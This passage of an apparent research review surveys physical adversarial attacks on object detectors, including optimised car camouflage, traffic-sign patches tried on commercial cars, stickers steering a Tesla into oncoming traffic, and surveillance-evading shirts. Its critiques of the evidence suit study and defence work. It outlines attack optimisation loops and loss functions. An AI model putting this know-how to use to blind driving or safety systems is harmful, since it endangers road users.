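A car is easier to model than a person because it doesn't bend as clothing does. But each new pattern costs far more to try on a car, which needs a coat of paint or a full wrap, than on a printed shirt. The pattern also has to work on the doors, bonnet, roof and back, because the attacker can't choose which side the camera sees. Researchers therefore usually design and test vehicle camouflage on 3D models. Many use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the game engine Unreal Engine 4.

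Simulation also makes comparisons fairer. When researchers photograph two painted cars one after the other, the sun moves between shots and the camera never returns to exactly the same spot. Lian, Pan and colleagues point out in *PADetBench* (2024) that such differences in angle and shadow can fool a network by themselves. A simulator can change the paint while keeping the angle, light and weather exactly the same.

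### From a texture to the detector's loss

A 3D car model has a mesh of small flat facets, which gives its shape, and a texture, which gives its colours. A common form of texture is the UV map, a flat image in which each point corresponds to a point on the car's surface. A renderer computes what a camera would see:

$$O=\mathcal R(M,T;\theta_c)$$

Here $M$ is the mesh, $T$ is the texture, $\theta_c$ describes the camera's position and direction, and $O$ is the resulting picture of the car.

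Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA* (short for Full-coverage Camouflage Attack), optimised a texture with this loop:

1. Take a CARLA image $I$ that contains a car, and the camera position that produced it.
2. Use a segmentation network to make a mask $m$ of the car's pixels.
3. Render a car with the current texture from the same camera position.
4. Paste the rendered car over the original one: $I_{\text{adv}}=m\odot O+(1-m)\odot I$.
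5. Run the detector on the result and compute the loss $L$.
6. Backpropagate to the texture, adjust its colours and repeat with other images.

Step 4 is the same replacement formula that defines a patch, with the whole car as the masked region. Step 6 depends on the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_{\text{adv}}}\cdot\frac{\partial I_{\text{adv}}}{\partial O}\cdot\frac{\partial O}{\partial T}$$

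The first factor comes from ordinary backpropagation through the detector, and the second is the mask. The third describes how each pixel changes when a point on the texture changes colour. A differentiable renderer can compute this factor, while a game engine normally outputs only the picture. The renderer that Wang and colleagues used approximates the gradient of rasterisation, the step that determines which facet each pixel shows.

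### CAMOU's learned approximation

*CAMOU* (2019) managed without a differentiable renderer. It trained a neural network to imitate the simulator and the detector together. Let $s(c,x)$ be the detector's score for a car with camouflage $c$ in scene $x$. The method alternates between two tasks: training the imitation $g$ so that $g(c,x)\approx s(c,x)$, and searching for the pattern that minimises the imitation's average score,

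$$\hat c=\arg\min_c\;\mathbb E_x\big[g(c,x)\big]$$

Unlike the simulator, the imitation has gradients. The search has to alternate with further training because the imitation is reliable only for patterns similar to those it was trained on. As the search moves towards new patterns, the simulator and the real detector have to supply new examples.

This approach limits how complex the pattern can be. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues reconstructed CAMOU in *ACTIVE* (2023) using its best original setting, a mosaic of 16 by 16 squares repeated over the whole car, so the search covers only 768 colour values. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) also produces mosaics, but uses a discrete search that needs neither the renderer's gradients nor the detector's parameters.

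The CAMOU paper reports that its camouflage hid vehicles in many tests and also worked on other vehicles, environments and detectors. Later comparisons were less favourable. In rendered images used by Wang and colleagues, YOLOv5 detected an unpainted car 92.07% of the time and one with CAMOU's pattern 74.01% of the time.

### Universal Physical Camouflage

*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) introduced UPC, a method for creating one pattern meant to work on every object in a category, including objects that bend. UPC attacks both stages of detectors such as Faster R-CNN, either to hide objects or to make the detector give them a chosen wrong label.

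The paper also introduced AttackScenes, a set of virtual scenes in which other researchers can repeat a test under the same conditions. It reports successful attacks in these scenes and in the real world. But in the images Wang and colleagues used, UPC was the weakest of the earlier attacks. YOLOv5 still detected the car in 82.41% of the images, and Faster R-CNN in 76.94%, compared with 86.04% for an unpainted car. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the pattern covering only some of the panels, which leaves it out of view from many angles.

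### Full coverage and a toy car

FCA paints everything except the glass, tyres and lights. Its loss is a weighted sum of three detector terms and a smoothness penalty:

$$L=0.05\,L_{\text{IoU}}+L_{\text{obj}}+0.5\,L_{\text{cls}}+L_{\text{smooth}}$$

$L_{\text{IoU}}$ measures how much the predicted box overlaps the true one, $L_{\text{obj}}$ is the objectness score, and $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the score for "car". Wang and colleagues trained the texture on YOLOv3 with 12,500 images, then tested it on other detectors with 3,000 new images.

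Attacking objectness with only the smoothness penalty added succeeded on only 46.16% of images for YOLOv5, compared with 82.83% for the class score and 90.96% for box overlap. In contrast, lowering objectness had worked best for Thys and colleagues' cardboard patch. The difference may partly be because FCA counts false detections as successes, so a misplaced box can count even though the detector still reports a car.

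Wang and colleagues lacked the funds to paint a real car, so for the physical test they printed the patterns on an office printer and stuck them on a toy car. They took 144 photographs of each pattern with a phone, from eight directions, at three distances and against three backgrounds. The table gives the share of images in which each detector found the car. DAS is an earlier attack that covers only the roof, bonnet and doors, and Wang and colleagues also made a version of it that covers the whole car.

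| Pattern | YOLOv5, rendered | YOLOv5, toy car | Faster R-CNN, rendered | Faster R-CNN, toy car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.07% | 100% | 86.04% | 88.89% |
| CAMOU | 74.01% | 72.22% | 69.64% | 44.44% |
| DAS | 72.58% | 100% | 62.11% | 65.28% |
| DAS, whole car | 60.52% | 94.44% | 51.43% | 43.06% |
| FCA | 32.07% | 65.28% | 34.00% | 24.31% |

FCA was the strongest pattern in every column, so the simulation correctly predicted the strongest pattern, but it predicted the order of the others poorly. CAMOU was weaker than both versions of DAS in the rendered images, but on the toy car it beat the original DAS against both detectors and the full version against YOLOv5. This may be because an office printer and a phone camera reproduce CAMOU's large squares better than fine detail.

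Against YOLOv5, FCA beat CAMOU by 42 percentage points in the rendered images but by only 7 points, or ten photographs, on the toy car. Neither test included a car with a random pattern, so some of the effect may come simply from an unusual paint job.

Wang and colleagues also rendered the FCA car from 120 directions at various distances and heights, against a plain background. At the longest distance, the attack succeeded 100% of the time in seven of the eight ranges of direction. But the success rate is calculated only from cars that the detector found before the attack, and the percentages imply that there were few of these at longer distances. For example, the 80.85% reported for one range at distance 15 corresponds to 38 of 47 images, although each range contained 90. The near-perfect results further away may therefore be based on very few images.

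### More faithful light and paint

FCA pastes a rendered car into a CARLA image, so the car doesn't receive the scene's light and shadows. In *ACTIVE*, Suryanto and colleagues applied FCA's texture to a car in Unreal Engine 4 and rendered the car and scene together. Their illustration shows that the detector missed the car in FCA's original image but detected it normally in the full rendering. One illustration doesn't establish a failure rate, but it suggests that FCA's texture was partly fitted to its renderer.

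The Differentiable Transformation Attack (DTA) is designed to combine realistic rendering with gradients. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), DTA trains a network to reproduce how rendering transforms an object's appearance. This resembles CAMOU's approach, but the network imitates only the rendering, so the attacker can still use the real detector's gradients. Suryanto and colleagues found DTA stronger than FCA, but DTA's repeated mosaic looks unnatural.

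Suryanto and colleagues then designed ACTIVE to transfer better to other vehicles and detectors. To compare it with CAMOU and DTA, they rebuilt both in the same environment, with textures optimised on an Audi e-tron against YOLOv3. Lian and colleagues list YOLOv3's detection scores as 86 on the unpainted car, 67 with a random pattern, 60 with CAMOU, 32 with DTA and 23 with ACTIVE. ACTIVE's advantage over DTA was larger on YOLOv7 (42 with ACTIVE, 59 with DTA) and smaller on the transformer-based PVT (52 with ACTIVE, 56 with DTA).

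These tests included a random-pattern control, which FCA's tests lacked. ACTIVE lowered YOLOv3's score by 63 points, while random paint alone lowered it by 19. CAMOU did only slightly better than random paint.

*RAUCA* also uses a differentiable renderer and optimises the texture for varied weather. Its extended version, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), changes the UV map directly instead of colouring the facets and then converting them into a map, because that conversion can weaken the attack. The training images cover more weather combinations and more viewpoints than the 128 fixed ones used before. The researchers also matched the simulated car's paint to the material of their physical camouflage. The paper reports that the larger training set substantially improved robustness and that the attack also worked in the physical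 world.

### A controlled comparison of 23 attacks

PADetBench puts patterns from 23 published attacks on cars, people and traffic signs in CARLA and tests them on 48 detectors. For each vehicle or person attack in the main comparison, Lian and colleagues generated 7,200 images:

$$3\text{ objects}\times10\text{ weathers}\times2\text{ heights}\times8\text{ directions}\times5\text{ distances}\times3\text{ places}=7{,}200$$

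The benchmark tests every attack in the same positions and conditions, alongside a clean version and one with random noise. It contains 8,256 evaluations, including additional tests of single factors such as weather or viewing angle.

Lian and colleagues found that vehicle attacks lowered average recall by up to 50%. ACTIVE's success rate exceeded 70% on some detectors, while other attacks did not reach 20%. Newer detectors were often harder to fool, but detectors with high accuracy on clean images were not always robust.

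The table compares mAP in the full benchmark with the scores from ACTIVE's comparison. Lian and colleagues could reproduce those scores to within a point by removing rain, snow, fog, darkness and long distances, so "easier" in the table means without these conditions.

| Detector | Conditions | No camouflage | Random | CAMOU | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7 | Easier | 93 | 86 | 83 | 42 |
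| YOLOv7 | Full | 90.6 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| PVT | Easier | 89 | 78 | 69 | 52 |
| PVT | Full | 82.8 | 71.9 | 59.2 | 35.5 |
| YOLOv8 | Full | 92.9 | 79.1 | 74.0 | 76.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | Full | 77.2 | 37.5 | 26.8 | 14.1 |
| DETR | Full | 63.6 | 11.4 | 2.5 | 4.8 |

ACTIVE's effect on YOLOv7 almost vanished in the full test, where random noise worked nearly as well. Lian and colleagues attribute such gaps to the harder conditions and to newer detectors. The PVT results don't fit the first explanation, because ACTIVE worked better against PVT in the full test than in the easier one. The two tests may have used different versions of PVT or different cars.

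The benchmark's success rate also needs care. Lian and colleagues define it as

$$\text{ASR}=1-\frac{M_{\text{attack}}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $M$ is the chosen score, usually recall. With the mAP scores in the table, ACTIVE has a success rate of 82% on Faster R-CNN. Random noise has 51% by the same formula, so much of ACTIVE's apparent success requires no optimisation. On YOLOv7, the two rates are 16% and 15%. Comparing attacks with the random pattern gives a much better estimate of what the optimisation achieved.

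Even the ranking of the attacks depends on the conditions. ACTIVE beat CAMOU by 41 points on YOLOv7 in the easier test and by about one point in the full test. On YOLOv8 and DETR, CAMOU was slightly stronger. A claim that one camouflage is better than another therefore needs to specify the detector, distances and weather.

### Where one patch keeps working

CARLA's streets are invented, so good results there may not carry over to a particular road. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) instead reconstructs real places from photographs using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs and can render it from new viewpoints.

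Yuan and Zhang take a patch computed from a single view and attach it to the object in the reconstruction. They recolour the existing blobs on the object's surface and add smaller ones for the patch's fine detail. The optimisation matches the attacked picture inside the patch and the clean scene outside it. It also keeps the new blobs from drifting off the surface, because drifting blobs could make the patch look right from the original viewpoint but wrong from others.

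Their result is an operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions under which the attack succeeds:

$$\mathcal E=\{\theta\in\Theta\mid S(\theta)=1\}$$

Here $\theta$ describes the camera's position, direction and lens settings, $\Theta$ is the range of conditions tested, and $S$ is 1 when the attack succeeds. When a model may fail even without a patch, the failure rate on the clean scene is subtracted.

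To check the reconstruction, they attached printed patches to three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder, and took an average of about 305 photographs of each object. They then rendered every scene from the estimated camera positions. The target model was an image classifier, so this did not test vehicle detection. The table gives some of the success rates, along with those for a flat patch that software distorted to fit each view.

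| Distance | Angle | Photographs | AdvScene | Flat patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The flat patch greatly overestimated success close up and at steep angles, where it seemed to work more than half the time but the real patch almost never worked. AdvScene avoided this error but overestimated success beyond 3 metres, the range that matters most on a road. Yuan and Zhang report 99.30% overall consistency, but this figure only compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. The flat patch scored 93.54% by the same measure, despite being wrong by about 60 percentage points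 in one row.

They then tested patches in 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes from Waymo, with 2,457 views of each. The patches succeeded mostly near the viewpoint used to compute them, and less often as the camera moved away. On the roadside signs in the Waymo scenes, moving the camera one way could weaken the attack much more than moving it the other way, because a car passes a sign on one side. The positions where the attack was weak or strong also differed between the detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles.

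Yuan and Zhang also used the reconstructions to test the standard techniques for making patches robust. Without EOT, patches almost never worked away from the original view. Training with changes of angle, scale and position restored most of the effect, whereas training only with blur or reduced camera quality barely helped. The non-printability score made little difference, but the virtual patches were never printed, so this result is weak evidence about the score's value in practice.

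### Editing photographs, including views from above

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses real photographs rather than simulated streets. An image-editing model repaints a car while preserving its shape. One version copies the look of the car's immediate surroundings, and another copies the look of something else in the scene. The loss combines terms for preserving the car's structure, matching the chosen style and lowering the detector's confidence.

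The paper tests this on ordinary photographs from COCO and on LINZ, a collection of photographs taken from directly overhead. The overhead photographs show mainly the roof and bonnet, so the pattern has fewer surfaces to cover than on a street. The paper reports that the camouflage transferred to unseen detectors and to the physical world. But an edited photograph shows the camouflage on only one side of the car. Someone painting the car for street cameras would also need colours for the other sides, and a car that matches the background in one parking space may not match it in the next.

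### How well rendered results predict filmed ones

PADetBench also includes attacks that other researchers had already filmed, and its results differ sharply from theirs. Faster R-CNN missed Chen and colleagues' ShapeShifter signs in nearly every frame of a real drive. In PADetBench's test at varying distances, its recall was 89.1% for an ordinary sign and only slightly lower, 86.1%, for ShapeShifter. AdvTexture clothing had fooled YOLOv2 in most frames of several filmed tests, but its median success rate over PADetBench's 48 detectors was 7%, the highest among the ten attacks on person detection that Lian and colleagues compared.

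These gaps could come from the choice of detectors rather than from errors in the renderer. The filmed attacks were mostly tested on the detector they were optimised for, while PADetBench tests many others, and ShapeShifter had already transferred poorly to other detectors in photographs. A fair test of the simulator would run the same detectors on filmed and rendered images of the same patterns.

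Realistic rendering doesn't establish that an attack will work outside the simulation. Lian and colleagues invite readers to pick out the simulated images from a set, then reveal that all of them are simulated. This is good evidence that the images look real to people, but an adversarial pattern can depend on details that people ignore. CARLA can vary sunlight and rain, but it doesn't reproduce a particular printer's colour errors or a particular camera's processing unless someone models them. Yuan and Zhang list shadows, weather, motion blur, print defects and reflective surfaces among the factors their tests omit.

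Wang and colleagues' toy-car test also differs from an attack on a real car, because paper on a small model doesn't reflect light the way paint on a full-size car does. Their phone was close to the toy, whereas a traffic camera views a real car through more air, haze and glare.

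## Tests on commercial products and in public use

A patch can fool a detector without affecting the product that uses the detector. A commercial car has its own camera and model, and other software decides what to do with each detection. Outsiders rarely have the model's parameters and usually see only what appears on the dashboard, so most tests on commercial cars are transfer attacks, which use patches developed on a different model.

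Researchers have run few tests of adversarial patches on commercial products or in public use. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, list six earlier works whose patches or posters hid traffic signs or created false ones in the physical world. Only two of the six included a commercial car, and each tested a single car model, while Wang and colleagues tested four.

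### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between detectors in physical tests: RP2, Zhao and colleagues' attack, and the attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022). None of the original groups had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks after consulting them. On the same kinds of detector as in the original papers, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% as published), Zhao and colleagues' attack 84.5% (60.5%), and Jia, Lu and colleagues' attack 98.7% (98.8%). Poor reproduction is therefore unlikely to explain the attacks' later failures.

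The researchers computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. They list five car models from 2023 and 2024 (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) and tested four of them. By agreement with the manufacturers, they do not identify the four cars and call them C1 to C4. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both. With six patterns for each of these five pairings of car and sign, there were 30 combinations.

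The tests took place on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. A driver approached each sign from about 50 metres away at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it (before passing a stop sign, or on passing a speed-limit sign). All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack | Surrogate model | Transfer rate in the original paper | C2, stop sign | All other pairings |
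|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv5 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 18.9% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLOv5 | 46.1% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLOv5 | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Jia and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |

Twenty-eight combinations failed every time and two succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. These figures measure different things, because the original papers mostly counted video frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign.

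Transfer rates between research models poorly predicted which attacks would work on the cars. RP2 had the lowest published rate, yet one of its patterns fooled C2 in all three runs. Jia and colleagues' attack had the highest, 89.8%, and never worked. That figure is an average over four detectors that they had trained on the same collection of Chinese road signs as the detector they attacked. A manufacturer's model has probably been trained on different images, which makes it a harder target.

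Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any one combination. Wang and colleagues argue that they can't calculate statistical significance when all three runs agree, and that a few more runs would be unlikely to change the result, but the uncertainty is easy to calculate. An attack that works 37% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all three runs, and an attack that works 63% of the time has the same chance of failing in all three. "Always" and "never" in these results could therefore reflect a wide range of true success rates. The overall finding is much firmer because it rests on 90 runs.

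Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They count every car sold by all five brands, including the brand they did not test, and assume that one model represents its whole brand, so "at least" is unjustified.

### Sign memory

Wang and colleagues investigated why so many attacks failed and found that most of the cars stored a sign once they had detected it. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there in every run, while C1 never did.

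Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps an object in memory for less than three seconds after detection stops. These three cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. It is useful in driving because a stop sign still applies when a lorry briefly blocks the camera's view of it.

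Sign memory has opposite effects on hiding and appearing attacks. A hiding attack has to work every time the car has an opportunity to detect the sign, because a single detection is enough for the car to store it. An appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose there are $m$ independent opportunities and the attack succeeds at opportunity $j$ with probability $p_j$. The chances of success over the whole approach are then

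$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}p_j,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-p_j)$$

If an approach gives ten independent opportunities, a hiding attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each one has a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of succeeding at all ten. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, so with a 10% success rate at each opportunity, its probability of success over the whole approach is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The appearing attack is therefore almost twice as likely to affect the car, although its success rate in a single test is nine times lower.

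If both kinds of attack have the same success rate $p$ at every opportunity, hiding can never be the easier of the two, because

$$p^m\le p\le 1-(1-p)^m$$

whenever there is at least one opportunity. The gap is widest at $p=0.5$. With five opportunities, the hiding attack then succeeds about 3% of the time and the appearing attack about 97%.

Real frames are not independent, because a patch that works in one will usually work in the next. If all ten opportunities succeed or fail together, the success rate over the whole approach stays at 90% for the hiding attack and 10% for the appearing attack. If success at one opportunity only makes success at the others more likely, the hiding attack's rate falls between 35% and 90%, and the appearing attack's between 10% and 65%. The formulas give the correct direction of the effect but can exaggerate its size.

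### Recalculating the published attacks

Wang and colleagues used this reasoning to convert frame-by-frame results into estimates for a whole approach. If a detector can recognise a sign from distance $d$, the car travels at speed $v$, and the system needs time $t$ to store a detection, the number of opportunities is

$$m=\frac{d}{vt}$$

The stop-sign attacks were printed and tested outdoors against research detectors at distances of up to 30 metres, and a separate success rate was calculated for each five-metre band. The table gives the results of the white-box tests.

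| Hiding attack | Average over frames | Estimate for the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. The low rate at close range greatly reduces the product of the rates but is obscured in the average over frames. When the researchers tried the same attacks on six other detectors, the average success rate over frames was 39.1%, and the estimated rate for the whole approach to the sign was 12.6%.

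Zhao and colleagues had published both a hiding and an appearing attack. In the white-box test, the hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames, but the appearing attack did better once memory was taken into account, with estimated success rates for the whole approach of 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. On the six other detectors, the estimates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing. Zhao and colleagues' poster with one pattern nested inside another also loses most of its advantage when memory is included. Adding the nested design to RP2's appearing attack raised the average success rate over frames from under 70% to over 80%, but raised the estimate for the whole approach only from 98.2% to 100%.

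These estimates depend strongly on $t$, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The experiments with parked cars showed only that one second is long enough. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. At 30 mph, that range of times gives between about two and about 45 opportunities. For RP2, the formula gives a success rate of about 15% with the longest time and practically zero with the shortest. The assumption of independence is also least realistic at the shortest time, where it applies to consecutive camera frames. The averages are useful for comparing attacks, but they don't predict the result for a particular car.

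### What memory leaves unexplained

Memory can't be the whole explanation for the failed attacks. C1 had no such memory, yet it resisted all six stop-sign patterns. C2, the only car that any pattern fooled, stored signs for at least a minute. Four cars are too few to establish a trend, but one would expect the opposite results if memory were the main protection.

C1 may have benefited from the scoring. An attack on a stop sign failed if the car displayed the sign before passing it, so even a car that stores a detected sign only briefly may have needed just a few correct detections in a row. The simplest explanation for most of the failed attacks, though, is that the patterns did not transfer to the manufacturers' models. The cars can't have taken the signs from stored maps, because no map would show temporary signs on the roof of a car park.

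It is also unclear why C2 was vulnerable. Wang and colleagues suggest that its manufacturer may have made the system more cautious to avoid false alarms, or that new research models take a long time to reach production cars. They also suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system differently for different signs, since the attacks worked on its stop-sign function but not on its speed-limit function. Testing these ideas would require access to the system. Wang and colleagues told all the manufacturers about their results, but their paper includes no replies.

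The slow approach probably made it harder to hide the sign than it would be on a road. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, while at 30 mph it takes less than four. If a patch had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, independently of the others, it would hide it for all 22 seconds about 10% of the time and for four seconds about 66% of the time. The tests kept to the car park's speed limit for safety, so the 6.67% figure may be too low for ordinary traffic.

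The tests on cars also covered only hiding attacks, and the calculations suggest that appearing attacks are more dangerous. Ma and colleagues' 97% success rate with false signs on two commercial car brands fits that prediction, although they used different patterns and did not set out to measure the effect of memory.

### Jia and colleagues' 2021 car

Before Wang and colleagues' study, Jia and colleagues reported a successful attack on a commercial car. Their paper contains two sets of tests, and most of its figures come from phone cameras and a YOLOv5 detector the researchers had trained themselves. They made full-size 40 km/h signs to the official specifications, filmed them from a car moving at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day, and ran the detector on the video.

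| Attack | Frames | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the sign | 824 | 96.48% |
| Make a false sign appear | 630 | 60.48% |
| Change the sign to any other | 525 | 90.48% |
| Change the sign to a 60 km/h limit | 645 | 92.87% |

The attacks' success depended heavily on light and distance. Signs meant to change the limit to 60 km/h almost never worked within 10 metres at night, and the false signs almost never worked beyond 25 metres by day. Jia and colleagues attribute much of the difference at night to reflections.

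In the second set of tests, the researchers drove an unnamed 2021 model past two altered signs, one designed to hide the 40 km/h limit and one to change it to something else. The car normally displayed a speed limit after passing the sign, but it did not display 40 after passing either altered sign. Wang and colleagues, who checked with the researchers, report that each test on the car was a single attempt.

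A single attempt can't show how often the car would miss an altered sign. Jia and colleagues describe the attacks as potentially life-threatening, but they tested only what the car displayed, not whether it would change its speed, and a driver who can read the sign doesn't depend on the display. Their hiding attack later failed in all 30 runs on Wang and colleagues' cars, so the 2021 car may have been unusually vulnerable, or its model may have been unusually similar to the one Jia and colleagues used to design the attack.

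### Stickers, a television and Tesla's replies

The best-known road demonstration involves lane markings, not signs. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested a Tesla Model S 75 running software from 2018. They had broken into the car's Autopilot computer so that they could feed it images and read its results, but they say that the lane attack and a related attack on the windscreen wipers both work without breaking into the target car.

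The researchers first tried to make a lane line disappear. Patches around the line removed it from the car's display, but even the smallest version that worked was conspicuous enough for a driver to notice. They concluded that lane recognition was robust against this kind of attack, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

Because the system tolerated incomplete lines, the researchers also tried the opposite attack, making it detect a lane that wasn't there. In a digital test, three tiny squares were enough. The researchers then put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the car would mistake them for a continuation of its lane. With Tesla's automatic steering function, Autosteer, switched on, the car followed the stickers into the oncoming lane.

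The lab does not say how many times it ran the test, and it describes no optimisation of the physical stickers. They seem to have worked because of their position rather than a computed pattern, so they are a borderline case of an adversarial patch. A sticker that works because it looks like part of a lane line exposes a different weakness. According to the lab, the car relied on cameras alone to recognise lanes and did not reject a lane that led into oncoming traffic.

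The attack on the wipers is closer to the usual definition. A fisheye camera filmed the windscreen, and a neural network turned the picture into a rain score between 0 and 1. Each query to the car took at least a second, which ruled out methods that need huge numbers of queries. The researchers used particle swarm optimisation instead:

1. Generate 50 random noise patterns.
2. Feed each one to the car's computer and record the rain score.
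3. Move each pattern towards the best version it has had so far and towards the best that any of the 50 has had.
4. Repeat until the score stops rising.

Noise over the whole image raised the score from 0.0113 to 0.8204 and turned on the wipers. Noise confined to a patch scored lower but still passed the threshold. The lab could not reproduce that patch physically, so it placed a television in front of the car and used the real camera's response to optimise the picture on the screen. Scattered black and white pixels had little effect, perhaps because the camera could not resolve them. Worley noise, a texture that resembles stone or water, turned on the wipers.

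Tesla disputed the practical importance of both attacks in replies that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings. It objected to the wiper attack on the grounds that drivers would not encounter a television directly in front of the windscreen, that the automatic setting was still in beta, and that drivers could choose the manual setting. It said of the stickers that "a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time" and should always be ready to do so.

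Tesla was more welcoming elsewhere, acknowledging the skill behind the report, although it did not qualify for a reward under the company's bug bounty programme, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. The South China Morning Post quoted Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as calling it "solid work". Both sides had commercial interests in the dispute. Tencent wanted to develop its own driving systems, which gave it an additional incentive to find flaws in a competitor's, as Schrader (2019) points out in *You Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*.

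Tesla's point about the television is fair, at least for the experiment as the lab ran it, though the lab suggests that an attacker could use an advertising screen on the back of a taxi. Tesla's point about the driver is weaker, because it describes what a driver ought to do without establishing that a driver could react in time.

### A dirty patch on the road

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) also targeted automatic steering. They designed a road patch that resembles dirt and makes the steering system misjudge the lane. Reaction time is central to their work, and they warn on the project page that a driver may not have enough time to prevent the car from leaving the road or hitting a vehicle in the next lane.

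Sato and colleagues targeted OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that runs on a device behind the windscreen and takes over steering from the car's own cruise mode. They describe it as a production system with performance close to that of Tesla's Autopilot. Its code is open source, which makes it much easier to study than the closed systems in Wang and colleagues' cars. Success against OpenPilot is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could fool a system without seeing inside it.

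Sato and colleagues report that the attack caused a collision in 100% of runs in different scenarios, even with common safety features such as automatic emergency braking. This figure applies to the scenarios they chose. It is not an estimate of how often a patch would cause a crash on a public road, and it shouldn't be combined with the results of the drives past printed signs. A separate progress report, *Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle* (2021), covers the effect on a real car and ways to make the patch easier to install and harder to notice.

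### Clothing for the public in 2026

Simon Weckert, an artist in Berlin, designed an adversarial shirt called Digital Camouflage, with blurred green and pink shapes that look like a floral print. He made it in response to police cameras that use AI to detect people and objects at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station in the city.

Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes testing the shirt in front of a demonstration camera that drew a green box round him labelled "PERSON". The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away. He repeated this with the same result.

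The camera ran a version of YOLO, the family of detectors Weckert had developed the pattern against. Weckert told Koebler that he started from a random pattern, measured how confidently YOLO detected a person, and changed the pattern step by step to lower that confidence. Koebler does not give the YOLO version, the distance or the number of trials.

The demonstration also lacked a control, such as an ordinary floral shirt of the same size. Koebler held the shirt up instead of wearing it, which could hide more of his body and would keep the pattern flatter.

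In comments reported by PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human*, Weckert says the shirt works because its strong colour changes activate the network's early layers and its overlapping shapes break up the body's outline. Neither account of the shirt describes an experiment that tests this explanation, and a pattern found by optimisation can work for reasons its designer doesn't know.

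Weckert told Koebler that he can't say for certain whether the shirt works on the police cameras, because the police have not revealed which algorithm they use. He also plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO, which suggests that he doesn't expect one design to keep working. Someone who buys the shirt has no way to check whether a particular camera can still detect them.

Bill Swearingen, a security researcher who spoke about adversarial clothing at the Black Hat USA 2026 conference, is raising funds for a clothing project called noRecognition. Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* reports that the project had raised more than $130,000 on Kickstarter by the end of August 2026. This is evidence of demand for the clothes, but it doesn't show whether they work.

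The podcast's description also distinguishes detecting a person from recognising a face, a difference buyers could easily miss. A shirt that removes the "person" box might stop a system that detects people before it looks for faces, but a system that searches the whole picture for faces could still identify the wearer, because the shirt leaves the face uncovered.

### Evidence of harmful use

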